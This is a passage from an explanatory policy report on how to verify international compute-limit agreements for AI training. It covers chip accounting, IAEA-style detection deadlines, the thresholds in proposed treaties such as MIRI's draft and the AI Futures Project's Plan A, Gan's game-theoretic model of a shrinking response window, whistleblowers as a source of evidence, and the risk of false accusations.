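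Investment creates a milder version of the problem. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's main investors, reportedly supplies it with about 20,000 chips, and competes with it through its own Qwen models. Some Alibaba employees were reportedly disappointed that Moonshot's models had beaten Qwen on several benchmarks with comparable training resources. If Alibaba noticed Moonshot breaking a rule and reported it, Alibaba would damage its own investment and lose a customer. If it studied Moonshot's work closely enough to confirm the breach, it would learn about a rival's methods. Even a count of chip-hours, which Heim and colleagues treat as non-confidential, can be valuable to a competitor.

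A regulator could check a company's own use by subtracting the chip-hours billed to customers from the total available. If a registry lists a company's chips and its customers' bills account for 60% of the available chip-hours, the company would have to explain the other 40%. That remainder would include idle time, repairs and internal research, so inspectors would need job logs or independent meters to separate them. For Google, a remainder of 1% would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 80 days.

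## Whether detection comes in time: models of agreements between states

Suppose a regulator learns from billing records in December that a company finished a forbidden training run in March. The company has had nine months to use the model and copy its weights, and closing its data centre would undo neither. A government that has paused its own AI development under an agreement has more to lose from late detection, so monitors need to find a rival's cheating while that government can still respond.

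### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines goals for both quantity and time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

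These deadlines follow from a rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. The agency assumes that the state has already built every secret facility it needs, rehearsed the process with dummy components and made the non-nuclear parts. It may accept longer deadlines where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. For significant diversions, it aims for a detection probability of about 90%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

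AI compute has some of the properties that make this system work. Few companies produce it, it is expensive, and a monitor can count it. Most of it also has legitimate uses, so inspectors have to account for it instead of banning it.

The table shows calculated conversion times, meaning how long a hidden cluster would need to complete runs of different sizes at 30% utilisation, assuming the developer has already tested its code.

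| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years | 107 years |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
| 100,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months |
| 1 million | 1 hour | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |

Under the nuclear rule, a monitor worried about a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 hidden chips would have a little over a month to notice that the chips were missing. With a million chips, it would have four days. No single deadline suits all cases, because a violator can shorten the conversion time by gathering more chips.

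The comparison with uranium has other limits. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and a trained model to enriched uranium. Removing uranium from a plant reduces the plant's stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

The significant quantity also depends on the physics of a bomb, which does not change. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, so an AI "significant quantity" would have to fall with it, and nobody knows what the right starting number is.

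### The limits in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Only four give thresholds, and their thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand.

The lowest threshold for a ban is in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would ban it above 10^27 and require licences from 10^25. The last two columns of the table show the smallest site that could reach each ban threshold within a year.

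| Proposal | Training ban | Licence or monitoring from | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 100 | 0.1 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not given | about 1,000 | 1 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 | 100 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 | 100 MW |

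Satellites could help enforce the two bans at 10^27. The other two bans, and the licences that start at 10^25, cover runs that fit into buildings drawing far less power than the 10 MW detection limit.

MIRI's draft therefore relies on controlling the chips themselves. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, which is stricter than requiring registration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in 24 days but would need almost seven years to perform 10^24. A secret project could still divide a larger run among many such clusters, with some loss of efficiency. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside monitored facilities.

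Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They note that some strong models are already only slightly above it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The drawback is that monitors would have to account for almost every AI chip in the world, including those in university laboratories.

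Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitor's work into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits drop, because monitors can follow known and new chips one by one at any limit. If tracking new chips works, though, monitors need to search only once, for chips made before the agreement began.

### Plan A and its hidden chips

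*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The forecasting group calls it Plan A to mark it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and continue training AI under a capability limit that they raise together. They stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and go further only in 2040.

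Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of chip production, locate all existing chips, and then move them into data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring technology for these sites does not exist yet, but Astral Codex Ten expects it to take only one or two years to build.

The forecasters think they could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records should lead to many of the others. They expect China to be able to hide at most the remaining 1.5%. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a passage from their supplement on secret projects that estimates the share at 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its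 own policies competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that monitors find some of them later.

That many chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 26 days, so the secret project could break every limit in the table above. The case for Plan A is that the secret project would still lose to the declared ones. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, and the declared projects have roughly a hundred times as much compute as the secret one. The forecasters calculate that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They also think monitors would very likely find a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents during those years, and they are more confident for the late 2030s because they expect reliable lie detectors by then.

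Today's records are much less complete than the 98.5% coverage that Plan A expects. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China through 2025 amount to about 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose. Koopmanschap and Barten hope to trace all but a million of 20 million H100-equivalents, which would leave 5% untraced. Neither figure is a direct test of Plan A's estimate, because no joint system existed. But the forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects, and that their analysis is still substantially uncertain.

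A Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) researcher who worked on the draft treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and that the number would shrink as chips wore out. This would be a more serious problem under MIRI's limits than under Plan A, because even 10,000 chips in one place could pass 10^24 FLOP in four days, and no declared projects would be advancing ahead of them. MIRI therefore relies on research restrictions and the threat of punishment to stop anyone from using unmonitored chips.

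### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

How quickly monitors must find a secret project depends on how far behind it starts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries, calculates this deadline, and then asks whether both countries would pay for the monitoring required.

One country leads and the other, the follower, is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs more than six months to draw level. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the time is:

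catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap in ability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve, and the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

During a pause that both countries respect, G stays the same. But both keep installing chips, so a project that starts cheating later has more compute and a higher a. By month 24 the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months, although neither country's models have improved. The catch-up time is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work, and Gan calls it the response window.

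A fixed deadline for detection would fail under these conditions. If the follower started cheating in month 12 and inspectors detected it ten months later, they would have met a one-year deadline, but the follower would have caught up after 8.61 months. The IAEA can keep the same deadlines for decades because the time needed to convert plutonium hardly changes.

Gan then assigns values to the possible outcomes. For each country, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.6, so once it discovers the cheating it does better to restart. If inspectors make true findings at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they catch a cheater within a window of w months is:

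chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Cheating stops being attractive when this chance reaches about 32%. At that level a cheater's expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m cannot exceed about 0.056 findings per month.

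| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would do better to race. This happens at month 18.9, while Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

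The end date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
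| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The leader's own chance to cheat also grows with compute | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

In Gan's example, the planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the figure of 31.8 months does not mean that the agreement fails then.

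These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the speed at which compute grows. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The leader's opportunity to cheat is also an assumption, fixed at 12 months in the main example. In the model, findings are always true, and being overtaken counts as losing even though the leader still reaches the final milestone first in the simulation.

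The model's results depend most on the values put into it. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race becomes so dangerous that a country discovering cheating would rather keep waiting than join in. Its threat to restart is then not credible until safety research has made racing less deadly, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a lower estimate of the danger, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost as soon as it begins.

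The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, but it too depends on a condition, which is that the follower's research capacity grows during the pause. The world's stock of AI compute has recently doubled about every nine months, not every six as in the example, so the window might close more slowly. If an agreement also stopped the growth of compute, the model would give no reason to expect the window to shrink. MIRI's draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues both include caps on chip production. Plan A deliberately adds compute, and the researcher Tom Davidson has criticised it for piling up "dry tinder" that a country could use for forbidden research if the deal collapsed.

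A 32% chance of detection is also far below the IAEA's 90%. It is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that 68% to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A one-in-three chance of detection would not deter a government that valued winning more or believed it was better than average at hiding.

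### People as sources, and several methods at once

Monitors inside declared data centres can work much faster than these deadlines require. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter exposed most disguised training runs within a day. The months-long deadlines matter for projects at hidden sites, which have no meter and where people may be the best source of evidence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggests checking that they are not working on secret national projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. One of its researchers guesses that if the top 500 stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present pace. Auditors could also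 work permanently inside the organisations that used to do frontier research, as two government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant.

If each of 500 staff on a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. With 50 staff it would be 22%. The 0.5% rate is invented for illustration, and a government can lower the real rate by choosing loyal people and watching them closely.

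Purchases could also expose a project, since 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million at the 2025 price. But intelligence agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they know something, and a government that must justify ending a treaty needs evidence it can show to others.

Several weak methods can together be a strong one. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

combined chance = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

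Three methods that each have a 12% chance of detecting cheating would together have a 32% chance, the level that deters cheating at the start of Gan's pause. If they kept producing evidence at the same rate, their combined chance within the shorter window at month 24 would be 17%. Reaching the IAEA's 90% within the first window would take 18 such methods.

Methods often fail for the same reason, though. Satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records are all less useful for smaller sites, so a small site may escape all of them. A state that hides a project may also control the utility, the staff and the inspectors' travel permits. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a project, together they would find it 87.5% of the time. If there were also a 20% chance that a single measure defeats all of them, the figure would drop to 70%, and adding more methods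 of the same kind could never raise it above 80%. A source that depends on different people or physical evidence would therefore help more than another satellite.

### What sceptics say

Some critics think that better algorithms will make any such agreement impossible to verify. In response to the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter objected that limits on giant data centres would not help if researchers published a method that worked on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if inspectors from both countries learned of such a method, each government could use it in secret. A third calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might match the computing speed of at least 1.5 million human brains, which could be plenty for an efficient program.

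Plan A's defenders accept part of this. The plan slows work on algorithms and gets most of its progress from added compute, because ideas, unlike chips, can spread to a secret project. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements between countries that do not trust each other become impossible. The plan has an end date partly for this reason and partly because arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

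Criminal groups might also try to obtain chips. A commenter asked MIRI how its treaty would stop a drug cartel from buying up chips that no longer had a legal use. MIRI's researcher called this a real problem but expected few chips to become useless, since owners could keep running existing models under monitoring. The researcher compared the remaining risk to the spread of other weapons of mass destruction, which governments try to prevent by denying suspects both materials and experts.

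Gan cites researchers who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, a rival that knows the location of every data centre would know where to attack. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and labour, so adding this risk would probably shorten the agreement.

False accusations are a larger omission. Suppose that in one year monitors have a 32% chance of exposing a cheater and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest country, and that one country in ten is cheating. Out of 1,000 cases, they would expose 32 cheaters and accuse 45 honest countries, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. If the chance of exposing a cheater rose to 90%, a third of the accusations would still be wrong.

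Wrong accusations also make honesty less rewarding. If each of two countries has a 5% risk of being wrongly accused, there is about a 10% chance that a false finding restarts the race. In Gan's example, this lowers the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to about 2.35. By a rough calculation with the example's other numbers, cooperation then ends at about month 8 instead of month 18.9.

The consequences depend on how governments respond to a finding. Scher and colleagues start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions but allow a coalition to disrupt a project by other means. The researcher who answered MIRI's critics is more explicit, and thinks leaders who feared extinction would destroy another country's AI infrastructure even if that country treated the attack as grounds for retaliation. This willingness to attack is meant to deter cheating, but it could start a war if the monitoring system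 wrongly flagged a data centre.

Governments could reduce that risk by checking each finding before acting on it, for instance by demanding an immediate inspection of the suspected site. But checking gives a cheater more time. In Gan's example, each month between a finding and the response shortens the agreement by about four months, and two months of checking would end cooperation within the first year.
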